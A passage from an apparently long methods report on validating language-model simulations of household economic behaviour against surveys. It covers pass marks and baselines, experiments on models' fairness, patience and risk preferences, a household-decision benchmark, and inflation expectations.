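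If households' readiness to shift spending between periods, σ, is 0.5, the consumption Euler equation implies that they then plan for spending to grow half a percentage point faster than the bank wanted. If their plans for next year stay the same, this year's spending falls by about 0.5%, or £5 billion for every £1 trillion of household spending.

The pass mark again follows from the equation:

largest error in expected inflation = tolerated error in spending growth / σ

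If planned spending growth must be right to within 0.1 of a percentage point, expected inflation must be right to within 0.2 of a point when σ, households' willingness to shift spending over time, is 0.5, and to within 0.1 when σ is 1. Orchard and colleagues point out that σ is much lower for everyday goods than for durable ones, so the same bias in expected inflation matters more to a forecast of car sales than to one of food sales.

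The calculation assumes that households follow the equation and that the bank relies entirely on the simulated survey, and neither is likely. Many households spend according to their current income and pay little attention to real interest rates. Central banks also look at professional forecasts and market prices. If the simulated survey has a weight of one quarter in the bank's estimate of expected inflation, a one-point bias shifts the estimate by a quarter of a point, and the bank can tolerate four times as much error in the simulation. If the bank only wants to know how much a message changes expectations, a constant bias cancels out.

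### What to put in writing before the test

A team should write down the human benchmark, the baseline, the error measure, the pass mark and the held-out data before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it can nearly always find some measure on which its simulation did well. Bafna and colleagues did most of this in public, registering their predictions, tests and thresholds on 8 July 2026, after the questionnaire was final but before any resident had answered it. A central bank could do the same whenever it adds a question to its household survey.

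Whether a simulation passes can depend on which human benchmark the team chooses. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) gives 0.2 to 0.5 as the typical share of a windfall that people spend. A simulated share of 0.35 would fall within that range but would be seven times a survey median of 0.05. The team should therefore specify whether the extra income is permanent or temporary, whether it is real or hypothetical, how long households have to spend it and what counts as spending. The definition of spending alone can change the benchmark a great deal. In *Using macro counterfactuals to assess plausibility*, Orchard, Ramey and Wieland re-examined a well-known finding that American households spent around 40% of their 2001 tax rebates on nondurable goods and services within three months. Under the standard official definition of that category, the share fell to 9% and was no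 longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also propose checking a spending share against history by multiplying it by a large past transfer, subtracting the result from what households actually spent, and asking whether the remainder is believable. For the 2008 rebates, some published spending shares imply that without the money, American spending on new vehicles would have dropped from $17 billion in March to less than $3 billion in June, then recovered by late summer. The lowest actual monthly figure in the recession was $12 billion. A validator can apply the same check to a simulated spending share in an afternoon, although a full version also needs a model of the economy.

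A baseline shows whether the simulation adds anything to a simpler method. The usual choice is a no-change baseline, which forecasts that each household will do or say what it last did or said. This baseline can be very hard to beat. In the Baltimore survey, 44 questions appeared in both 2025 and 2026, and their average answers ranked almost identically in the two years, with a correlation of 0.98. A simulation would add little for those questions. For new questions, two simple statistical baselines scored only 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.71 for the simulation.

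It also helps to know the best score any method could get. Bafna and colleagues split their human respondents into random halves and compared the halves. When they ranked the questions by how differently conservatives and liberals answered, the two halves' rankings had a correlation of only 0.35, so no simulation could have reached a pass mark of 0.6.

The error measure has to match the quantity the decision depends on. Many researchers score predictions by their average absolute error, which ignores whether each prediction was too high or too low. This measure favours predicting the median, but the effect of a transfer depends on the mean. Suppose 60 households in 100 spend 5% of a transfer and the other 40 spend 50%, so the mean is 23%. A simulation that predicts 5% for every household has an average absolute error of 18 points. One that predicts 23% for every household gets total spending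 right but has a larger error of 21.6 points. In the textbook model, the simulation with the better score would understate the effect of the transfer by a factor of almost six. The same reasoning applies to the 5% in *HouseholdBench*, which is a median. If households receive transfers of different sizes, the mean also has to give more weight to those that receive more.

The team should state the pass mark as a range and require the whole margin of error to fall inside it. Teams often pass a simulation because a test found no significant difference from people, but a test on 50 people will miss all but the largest differences. Bafna and colleagues used their thresholds just to test whether the simulated ranking was better than no relation at all. With only 22 questions, the 95% interval around their result of 0.71 ran from 0.34 to 0.90. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test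 whether such rankings lead to better choices of questions. A team drafting a survey might instead require that the simulation's top ten include at least eight of the ten questions it would keep based on human evidence. If overshooting is worse than undershooting, as with a transfer the ministry cannot take back, the range need not be symmetrical.

Held-out data are human answers that nobody uses to write the prompt, choose the temperature or train the model. They should also be absent from the language model's own training data. Otherwise there may be leakage, where answers or later events that the model saw in training inflate the test result. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people found only one that used new scenarios. *HouseholdBench* holds out whole calendar quarters so that the test includes economic conditions absent from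 the fine-tuning data. It also keeps a separate set of answers released after 16 February 2026, which is later than most of its models' knowledge cutoffs.

Hullman and colleagues describe another option for a ministry that cannot wait for new data. The ministry lists every version of the transfer it might consider, varying the amount, timing and recipients, and puts a random sample of these to people. It uses half of the sample to improve the prompt and the other half to measure the error. Because the ministry picked the versions at random, the measured error is a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the language model has memorised some of the answers. The estimate applies only to versions on the list, and if the ministry changes the prompt after seeing the second half, it needs new human answers to test the change.

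## Testing the model's own preferences: fairness, risk and patience

A persona rarely specifies a household's patience or its attitude to risk, although decisions about saving and borrowing depend on both. The language model has to fill these gaps and may do so in much the same way for every household. A validator can measure these default preferences with experiments that economists already run on people.

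### Recovering preferences from choices

Economists infer preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. They vary the options until a person switches from one to another, then work out which preferences would explain the switch.

Suppose an unemployed worker receives £50 a day in benefits. Each day brings an offer of a permanent job that pays either £100 or £200 a day, with equal probability. The worker's patience is a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of £1 paid tomorrow. Taking a job at £100 is worth 100 / (1 − δ) in total. Waiting is worth £50 now plus δ times the average value of tomorrow's offer. If the worker is exactly undecided about the £100 job, the two are equal:

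100 / (1 − δ) = 50 + δ × 150 / (1 − δ)

The solution is δ = 0.5. A worker who turns the job down must be more patient than that, and one who takes it must be less patient. Varying the wage and benefit level narrows the range of possible values for δ.

The method only works if the choices are consistent. No value of δ explains a worker who accepts £90 but refuses £110 in the same circumstances. People occasionally make mistakes like this, so researchers usually allow for random error and estimate the preferences that make all the choices together most likely.

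### Sharing money

For *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper published in January 2026, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues ran such experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, which was small even then.

The first experiment was a version of the dictator game. The model plays Player A, who offers Player B a share of a pot of money. They divide the pot that way if B accepts, and A keeps all of it if B refuses. A therefore loses nothing by offering zero, and a larger offer suggests some concern for B. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Google's Gemma 3 offered zero every time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to zero.

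To turn the offers into preferences, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

value to A of offering *p* = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the money A keeps. The α term penalizes A for ending up with more than B, and the β term penalizes A for ending up with less. If A has offered less than half, offering one more percentage point of the pot costs A one point but narrows the gap between the players by two, so the value changes by 2α − 1 points. If α is above 0.5, the value rises, and A should keep raising the offer until the split is equal. Going past half costs money and opens a gap in the other direction. If α is below 0.5, A should keep everything. The formula treats offers in between as random noise, whose size is a third parameter, λ.

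The paper gives its estimates as logarithms, and the table converts them all back. For example, Phi 4's log α of 0.394 becomes an α of e^0.394, or 1.48.

| | α: weight on having more than B | β: weight on having less than B |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
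| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| People, as the paper quotes them | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied, so there was nothing to estimate. The estimate for Scout is very imprecise, and its margin of error extends below 0.5.

The human figures come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. Here, α is the weight on having more than the other player and β the weight on having less, but Fehr and Schmidt's original formula used the opposite labels. The paper does not say which convention the human figures follow. If they follow the original, the human counterpart to the models' α is 0.49, not 0.42. Both numbers are below 0.5, so under this formula the average person would keep the money, while eight of the nine models would split it equally.

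Cook and colleagues conclude that most models are notably more averse to inequality than people are. The direction seems sound, but the sizes of the estimates are doubtful. In the formula as published, the probability of each offer depends only on (2α − 1) / λ and (1 + 2β) / λ, and two quantities cannot determine three unknowns. The estimates for Phi 4 are 1.48 for α, 1.82 for β and 0.31 for λ, but values of 0.81, 0.24 and 0.10 would give practically the same probability for every offer. The data can show whether a model's α is above or below 0.5, but not that the model is three times as averse to inequality as a person.

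The offers also depended on the wording. In the first-person version, the prompt describes a pot to "be divided between us", so the model is sharing with the user. In the third-person version, the prompt describes Players A and B and assigns the model the role of Player A. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 16% in the first person and 44% in the third, while Maverick's offer fell from about 20% to 2%. When asked only to advise Player A, both Mistral Small models and both Llama models recommended offers near zero. But that prompt also included the statement that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the change of role may not be the cause.

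Personas had little effect on most of the models' offers. Cook and colleagues gave eight of the models 60 detailed personas. Differences among the personas explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other seven models. One model, playing an accountant, offered 45% and justified it by an accountant's professional values. A reviewer who read only such explanations could easily think the persona had influenced the offer.

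### Waiting for a better offer

The second experiment was a job search like the one above, with wages drawn from a bell curve and a small daily chance of dying. For each set of conditions, the researchers looked for a wage at which the model switched from refusing to accepting, then solved for the discount factor.

The average discount factor was between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. Each period was a day, so even a factor of 0.8 means that £1 in ten days is worth about 11 pence now. A household that discounted the future this steeply could not save for a holiday or a pension.

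These figures probably don't measure patience. The model's instructions were to maximise its lifetime income, so its only reason to discount the future was the chance of dying. A model that accepted a poor wage is more likely to have misjudged the value of waiting than to have discounted the future heavily. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below their unemployment benefit, which is a mistake at any level of patience. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer.

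The estimates were also too unstable for a central bank to use in a model of saving. For the same model and wording, their standard deviation across different wages and benefits was typically 0.2 to 0.3, although a household's patience should not depend on either. Describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

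### Taking risks

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers summarised the choices with one number, γ, in this formula:

value = expected return − γ × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

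A positive γ means the chooser dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive γ, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 11% with a standard deviation of 30%. The second adds 5 to the expected return and 885 to the bracket, so it is the better choice only if γ is below 5/885, or about 0.0056. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, would choose the riskier investment, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, would choose the safer one. A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini to save money could therefore reverse its result.

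Buchanan and Foster did not test people, so their results cannot show whether the models are too cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing who answered questions about lotteries. In one Sydney question, respondents chose between a certain 8 and an equal chance of 20 or 0.5, which is worth 10.25 on average. The researchers gave the models each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. Both models were more risk averse than the people, especially GPT-4o. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese produced answers further from the human ones than prompts in English did.

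This is the closest of these experiments to a simulated household survey, but both models are now old. The prompt may also have encouraged caution, because it described the task as a survey of risk attitudes and included an instruction to compare the expected income with the potential risks. The Dhaka respondents were all men, most of them taxi drivers.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy tested much newer models in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (November 2026). They began with 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to score. They compared these with 547 people on three kinds of test: a questionnaire about risky activities, choices between a lottery and a certain payment, and personal dilemmas such as whether to change career.

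The researchers found the models slightly more risk averse than people overall, but the result depends on the test. On the questionnaire, the models averaged 2.67 on a seven-point scale and people 3.03, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks. The models also preferred safer advice on the dilemmas. But people were more cautious on lotteries with a $10 prize, valuing a lottery at 41 cents less than its average payout, compared with 18 cents for the models. The models often treated the lotteries as maths problems, and their score was close to the 17 cents that a chooser who simply maximised the average payout would get on the same list of questions.

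This conflicts with the cross-cultural result, where models were more cautious than people on lotteries too. The most likely reasons are differences in the models' age and in the prompts, since Song and colleagues asked for a described person's choice while Fish and colleagues asked for advice. The stakes also matter. With prizes of $1,000 or more, the newer models on average valued a lottery at 32% below its average payout. Nobody knows whether people would do the same in this experiment, because the researchers could not afford to pay out such prizes.

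A validator also cannot assume that one test of risk can replace another. Among the 29 models, questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. Most of Anthropic's Claude models scored as relatively willing to take risks on the questionnaire but were relatively cautious about large lotteries. People's questionnaire scores also predicted which advice they preferred, though not the advice they wrote. If a simulation studies how households divide their savings, its validators should test it on choices about savings.

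### Order, extra options and wording

Buchanan and Foster also found that the models' choices were consistent in some ways. Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and the models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The order of the options was a bigger problem. When the two investments were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one of the two letters more than 95% of the probability, on average. This is harmless when the options are identical, but the bias also affected choices between different investments. The researchers presented each pair to the seven open-weight models in both orders and counted how often position decided the answer, so that the model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one investment was clearly better. It happened in 14% of cases when one had a higher return and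 more risk, and in 42% when the two were about equally attractive by the model's own estimated preferences. Policy questions often involve such close choices, because a small change in an interest rate or a subsidy only changes the decisions of households that were nearly undecided.

GPT-4o's choice between two investments changed when a third, worse than both, was added, although the addition should have made no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. This corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn an even split between the first two options into 85 to 15.

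Rewording the question changed some estimates greatly. When a compact list replaced full sentences, γ for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which moved the model from among the most cautious in the group to almost indifferent to risk. For Gemma 4, the largest change across three wordings was from 0.0044 to 0.0050. Stability across wordings therefore needs to be tested for each model.

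The evidence is mixed on whether letting a model reason first makes it more consistent. When Buchanan and Foster tested this on four small models, the bias towards one position grew. The reasoning versions of Phi 4 also did worse than the ordinary version in the job search. Fish and colleagues, however, found that more capable models gave more consistent answers on risk, and that the link between questionnaire scores and advice was stronger with more reasoning. These results may be compatible if reasoning helps large models but not small ones, though nobody has run the same tests on both.

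### Where the preferences come from

Cook and colleagues suggest two main causes: developers train models on human judgements of which answers are better, and people tend to reward answers that seem fair, helpful and polite. A model trained this way may give up money in a game because a generous answer looks better. The same training could explain hasty decisions, since users like direct answers without many follow-up questions.

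The other cause is that the models' training data includes descriptions of these experiments. Many models identified the job search as a standard economic problem. In the dictator game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% on the grounds that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That finding comes from the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In this dictator game, a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. Gemma 3's justification for a selfish offer contained the same error: "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." An offer based on this confusion is weak evidence of a model's concern for the other player.

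To reduce the influence of this knowledge, the researchers disguised the dictator game as a currency trade with the same payoffs. Both Llama 4 models then offered zero, and other models' offers also moved towards zero. This fits the idea that the models had been recalling the literature. But the disguise also replaced a fellow player with an institutional buyer, which could have lowered offers too, since people are also less generous to strangers. The researchers say they did not try to separate the two causes. One way to start would be to compare an open-weight model before and after its training on human judgements, because both versions were trained on the same textbooks.

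Neither cause explains why a model would favour option A over an identical option B. This preference looks more like a side effect of how models process lists, and a more realistic persona is unlikely to remove it.

### A short test battery

A team can run all but the last of the following tests in a day or two. The team should use the same model version, personas, temperature and answer format as in the planned simulation, since most of the results above describe models with no persona.

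| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Offer one option that is better in every way | Some households choose the worse one, such as a wage below their benefit |
| Present the same two options in both orders | The choice stays in the same position |
| Add a third option that is worse than both | The split between the first two changes |
| Reword the question, change from first to third person, or translate it | The estimate moves by more than the error the decision can bear |
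| Raise one amount in small steps | Households switch back and forth, or never switch |
| Multiply the stakes by 100 | Exact calculation at £10 turns into strong caution at £1,000 |
| Disguise the experiment and ask for reasons | The answer changes although the payoffs have not, or the reasons cite published experiments or the rules of another game |
| Put the same questions to people | The average is outside the agreed range, or the households barely differ from one another |

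If the model fails the first test, the team should stop the work, because the simulated households are not responding to the content of the question. The next six results need more judgement. People also react to the order and framing of options, so a simulation that did not react at all would be unrealistic too. It should react in the same direction as people and by a similar amount, which the team can check only by varying the human survey as well.

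Some failures are easy to work around. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair of investments in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels a constant bias towards one position. They also changed one model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it. Wording is harder to correct for because no version is neutral, so the safest choice is to use the exact wording of the human survey.

A simulation that passes all the other tests still needs to be compared with people. In the dictator game, Gemma 3 offered zero under all three standard wordings and for every size of pot. Its answers were consistent, but they would badly misrepresent how people share money.

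## Testing predicted spending, job and housing decisions against household surveys

Experiments with lotteries and shared pots of money show how a model makes trade-offs. A ministry usually needs more practical predictions, such as how much households will spend next quarter or how many unemployed people will find work. Surveys have recorded such decisions for decades, so validators have plenty of data for outcomes analysis. The broadest test of this kind is *HouseholdBench*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued as a working paper on 26 October 2026.

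The researchers built 32 prediction tasks using 21.7 million observations from six American surveys. Four of the surveys record mainly what people did: how much they spent, whether they worked, what they earned and where they lived. The other two, run by the University of Michigan and the New York Fed, deal mostly with expectations. Nine tasks cover spending and saving, five cover income, ten cover work, three cover expectations about the economy and five cover housing. Eighteen tasks require a number, nine a category and five a set of probabilities.

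One prompt describes a 48-year-old widow in the South with a bachelor's degree and an income of $28,500. It lists her spending in three consecutive quarters, most recently $4,046, along with recent figures for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. It also includes a $300 tax rebate she received in the following quarter. The model has to predict her spending in that quarter. She actually spent $4,643.

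Most simulated households are based on far less information than this. The Bank of England researchers' personas, for example, included no record of the person's earlier answers. A good score on *HouseholdBench* is therefore weak evidence that a simulation using only demographic personas is accurate.

### What the models had to beat

The researchers compared 13 language models with two statistical methods. One is the no-change baseline, which repeats a household's earlier value. For the widow, it predicts $4,046 again, which is $597 too low. Where there is no earlier value, the baseline uses a default the researchers chose, such as spending none of an increase in income.

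The other method is a gradient-boosted tree. A decision tree sorts households with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they spent more than $5,000 last quarter, and gives the same prediction to everyone in the same final group. Boosting adds many trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose the current prediction for a household is $5,000, and the next tree groups it with households that spent $600 less than predicted. The program applies only 5% of this correction, so the prediction falls by $30 to $4,970. For numeric tasks, the researchers allowed up to 1,000 trees, but stopped adding them earlier if predictions on separate data no longer improved.

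The boosted trees had a large advantage. The researchers trained them separately for each task, on up to 400,000 human answers, while the language models received no examples. But nobody can train a tree on responses to an untried policy, so the trees are an alternative to simulated households only where plenty of human data exist.

### How the scoring works

For tasks that require a number, the researchers used the relative mean absolute error:

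relative error = sum of the model's absolute errors / sum of the no-change baseline's absolute errors

A score below 1 beats the baseline. Here is an example with three invented households:

| Household | Last quarter | This quarter | Model's prediction | No-change error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,300 | $1,000 | $700 |
| B | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,200 | $0 | $200 |
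| C | $9,000 | $8,000 | $8,850 | $1,000 | $850 |
| Total | | | | $2,000 | $1,750 |

The model scores 0.875 (1,750 / 2,000), close to the best score any language model achieved. Its predictions are still wrong by $583 on average, compared with $667 for the baseline.

To measure bias, the researchers kept the plus and minus signs on the model's errors. These errors are −700, +200 and +850, which add up to +350. Dividing by the same 2,000 gives +0.175, so the model predicts too much spending overall.

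For categories, the researchers calculated an F1 score for each possible outcome:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

They then averaged these scores with equal weight, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. This average, called macro-F1, is 1 for perfect predictions. For probabilities, they measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the person's. If a person sees a 40% chance of moving house and the model's answer is 30%, the probabilities of moving and not moving each differ by 0.1, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1.

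### What the models scored

The table shows results for the two statistical methods and five of the language models. Policy-response tasks are those where the prompt includes a policy, a shock or an imagined scenario.

| | Relative error, all 18 numeric tasks | Without a policy or shock (8) | Policy-response (10) | Macro-F1, 9 categorical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.811 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
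| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.915 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| No-change baseline | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Seven of the eight proprietary models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, beat the baseline on numeric tasks by 5% to 12%. The eighth and four of the five open-weight models came within 1% of the baseline, and the smallest open-weight model had 30% more error than the baseline. Fable 5.1 did slightly better on policy-response tasks than on other tasks, which is encouraging because nobody had trained it for them. The models' accuracy held up on data released after their knowledge cutoffs, so leakage is a less likely explanation for their scores.

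None of the models improved on the no-change baseline when predicting the probabilities people would state. In the four probability tasks without a policy or scenario, 27% of people's answers were identical to the ones they gave a month earlier, and the models tended to revise answers that people had not changed. A team filling a one-month gap in a panel survey would do at least as well by reusing each person's last answer.

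The overall ranking is a poor guide to performance on particular topics. Fable 5.1 was the best language model overall, but its average position on the spending and saving tasks was 6.0, behind four other language models. GPT-6 Astra was the best language model on those tasks, with an average position of 4.4, but it averaged only 8.6 on housing. Fable 5.1 averaged 4.4 on housing, better than even the boosted trees, which averaged 5.8.

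None of the 13 models is from Google, and developers replace their models quickly. The researchers have published their data and code and maintain a leaderboard, so a team can test the exact version it plans to use.

### Likeliest outcomes and population shares

In one task, the models had to predict whether an unemployed person would be employed, unemployed or out of the labour force a month later. About half of the people were still unemployed, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted unemployment for 94% to 100% of the whole group. The three models identified none of the people who left the labour force.

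This looks like a gross error, but even a perfect forecaster could produce it. The prompt required a single category for each person, so the best answer was the likeliest one. Suppose 100 unemployed workers fall into two groups with these chances:

| Time out of work | Workers | Still unemployed | Finds work | Leaves the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 60 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
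| Longer | 40 | 60% | 15% | 25% |

Continued unemployment is the likeliest outcome in both groups. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly and gave each worker's likeliest outcome would predict that all 100 stay unemployed. The expected number is 60 × 0.44 + 40 × 0.60, or about 50. To estimate a population share, a team therefore has to average the probabilities:

predicted share = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

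Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* stays unemployed. Randomly drawing one outcome for each person using these chances gives about the same share in a large sample. Taking a majority vote over many draws for each person does not, because it again assigns each person their most likely outcome.

*HouseholdBench* did not collect probabilities in this task, so its results do not show whether the models misjudged the probabilities or just gave the most likely category. A validator can find out by asking the same model for probabilities. If the average is close to 50%, the model is usable for population shares and the only problem was the question.

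The choice of score can also change which prediction method ranks higher. Suppose half of unemployed workers stay unemployed, a quarter find jobs and a quarter leave the labour force. Predicting unemployment for everyone is right 50% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.22. Assigning the three outcomes at random in the correct proportions is right 37.5% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.33. The random method uses no information about individuals, but only it gets the overall unemployment figures right.

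A finance ministry that relied on the models' categories without checking them would badly misjudge the cost of unemployment benefits. The average spell of unemployment lasts two months if half of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, but about 17 months if only 6% do.

Predicting the same outcome for everyone also hides the effects of policy. GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every person in five of the nine categorical tasks. If a model predicts that everyone will stay unemployed whether benefits last six months or a year, the estimated effect of longer benefits is zero.

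### The extra income question

The models' largest overestimates were on policy-response tasks, where they predicted stronger reactions than people reported. Asked what share of a 10% income increase they would spend or donate, people gave a median answer of 5%. The same three leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

*HouseholdBench* describes the income increase as permanent, but neither the survey question nor the models' prompt mentions permanence. The New York Fed's *Questionnaire for SCE Spending Survey* asks people to imagine that next year their household has "10% more income than you currently expect".

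The omission matters because economic theory gives very different answers in the two cases. If we ignore interest, a household that wants steady spending over the next 40 years should spread a one-time $5,000 evenly over those years, which means spending $125 of it, or 2.5%, in the first. If it receives an extra $5,000 every year, it can spend all of it every year. People's answer of 5% was close to the theory if they had a single good year in mind. If they had a permanent raise in mind, 5% was much too low, and the models' 30% to 40% was closer.

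People and models also answered in different formats. People first chose from seven options, such as saving all of the money, using all of it to pay down debts, or spending some and saving some. Only those who chose a mixture then gave percentages. The models were asked directly how much they would spend or donate, without seeing the list. The list may have lowered people's answers by reminding them of their savings and debts, so part of the gap could come from the format. A validator can easily check this by giving the models the original two-step question.

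The gap also shrinks when the comparison uses the average, which matters more than the median for total spending. The New York Fed counts "spend or donate all of it" as 100% and publishes average shares, according to its *Interactive Chart Guide for SCE Spending Survey*. In December 2018, people would have spent or donated an average of 17.2% of the extra income, saved or invested 45.7% and used 37.0% to pay down debts, according to *Just Released* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. These shares had barely changed since 2015.

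A prediction of 35% is only twice this average. In the textbook formula for a transfer, the overstatement falls from a factor of ten to less than three. The boosted trees would not solve the problem, because the researchers trained them to minimise absolute error, which also favours the median.

### Stated answers and actual spending

Even a perfectly worded question would reveal only what people say they would do. Economists have studied the American tax rebates of 2001 using both what households said and what they spent. Shapiro and Slemrod (2003), in *Consumer Response to Tax Rebates*, surveyed households that autumn and found that only 21.8% of recipients said the rebate would lead them mostly to spend more. Johnson, Parker and Souleles (2004), in *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001*, estimated from recorded spending that households spent 20% to 40% of the money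 on non-durable goods within three months, and about another third in the following three months.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because 21.8% is a share of people and the other figures are shares of money. If the people who mostly spend their rebate spend 80% of it and everyone else spends 20%, the average share spent is about 33%.

In *Reported Effects versus Revealed-Preference Estimates*, Parker and Souleles (2019) compared how households said they responded to the 2008 payments with estimates based on their measured spending. Households that reported a larger response did spend more, and the two methods gave similar averages. This supports using stated answers, at least when people describe money they have actually received, since questions about a hypothetical raise next year are harder to answer.

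Recorded behaviour does not give a definitive answer either, because economists disagree about how to measure it. Orchard and colleagues estimate that households spent 30% of the 2008 payments, and they consider an earlier estimate of 50% to 90% very high.

The models' 30% to 40% is therefore well above the share of extra income people say they would spend, but close to some estimates of the share they spent from real payments. This does not show that the models were right, because a one-off rebate differs from a 10% raise and the task was to predict people's answers. But it does mean that the right human benchmark depends on how the simulation will be used. A central bank that wants to replace the survey question should compare the simulation with the survey's answers, while a ministry that wants to set the size of a transfer should compare it with estimates of spending after earlier transfers.

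### Real events and imagined ones

The 14 policy-response tasks mix these two kinds of benchmark.

| Type of task | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Real events and reported outcomes (8 tasks) | Spending after the 2001 and 2008 payments; daily spending around Social Security payment dates; food spending after a job loss; later pay; later employment; a partner's work and earnings; job finding under different benefit durations |
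| Imagined changes and stated answers (4 tasks) | Use of a 10% gain or loss in income; effects of tax and benefit changes; the most a buyer would pay for a home under other financing terms; the chance of moving if the household could keep its mortgage rate |
| Real circumstances and stated answers (2 tasks) | Expected inflation after an inflation surprise; the lowest acceptable wage and preferred hours |

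The real events are better evidence about behaviour, although people still reported the outcomes themselves. The imagined changes are useful where no real episode exists, but the answers can be surprising. In the researchers' example of the home-buying task, a renter said they would pay at most $65,000 for a home, whether the mortgage rate was 4.5% or 6.5%. A model that applied the usual arithmetic of mortgage payments would wrongly predict a lower price at the higher rate.

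The rebate tasks score a household's total spending, not the rebate's effect on it, so a model could score well even if the rebate hardly changes its predictions. The widow's spending rose by $597 in the quarter. Her $300 rebate would account for $60 of her spending if she spent 20% of it, and $180 if she spent 60%. A model could therefore get the share she spent wrong by 40 percentage points and add only $120 to its error.

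A validator who needs to know how a rebate affects spending can simulate each household with and without the rebate in the prompt, divide the difference in predicted spending by the size of the rebate, and compare the result with estimates from recorded spending. *HouseholdBench* does not report this comparison.

### Reading a good average beside a large bias

A good average score can hide a very bad result on one task. A model that scored 0.81 on 17 numeric tasks and 2.0 on the eighteenth would average 0.876, slightly better than Fable 5.1. On the eighteenth task, which might be the only one a ministry cares about, its error would be twice that of a forecast anyone could make without the model.

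The same thing can happen within a task. The extra income task also includes a 10% fall in income, and on average people said they would cover 75% of the loss by cutting spending. Suppose a household answers 5% for the gain and 75% for the loss, and a model predicts 35% and 75%. The no-change baseline predicts zero for both, so its errors total 80 points and the model's total 30. Scoring the two answers together gives the model an excellent 0.375 (30 / 80), but scoring the gain alone gives it 6 (30 / 5).

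A validator should therefore use the average as a screening test. If a model cannot beat the no-change baseline across a broad set of household decisions, there is little reason to trust it on a new one. If it can, the validator still has to find or calculate the signed error for the quantity the policy decision depends on, in that decision's units, and compare it with the agreed pass mark. A low error on food spending or house moves does not make up for a predicted spending share that is too high.

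If a transfer's effect must be within 20% of its target, a simulated spending share of 35% fails by a wide margin if the true share is 17%, the average that people stated, and only narrowly if it is 30%, which Orchard and colleagues estimated for 2008. A validator could reasonably reject the model for this purpose and still approve it for forecasting household spending next quarter if its score and bias on that task were good enough.

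## Testing inflation expectations and reactions to central bank messages

A simulation of inflation expectations can be right or wrong in three separate ways. It can match the level, so that simulated households expect 5% inflation when real ones do. It can match the differences between groups, such as how much higher tenants' expectations are than homeowners'. It can also match how far a central bank message changes expectations, even when the level is wrong.

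This report has already discussed three of the four main studies. The fourth, *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025), put questions from the New York Fed's survey to seven models. None of the four studies tests all three things against the same people.

| | Main model | Simulated households | Period | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,111 and 4,472, copied from respondents | November 2022 and February 2023 | Level and group differences |
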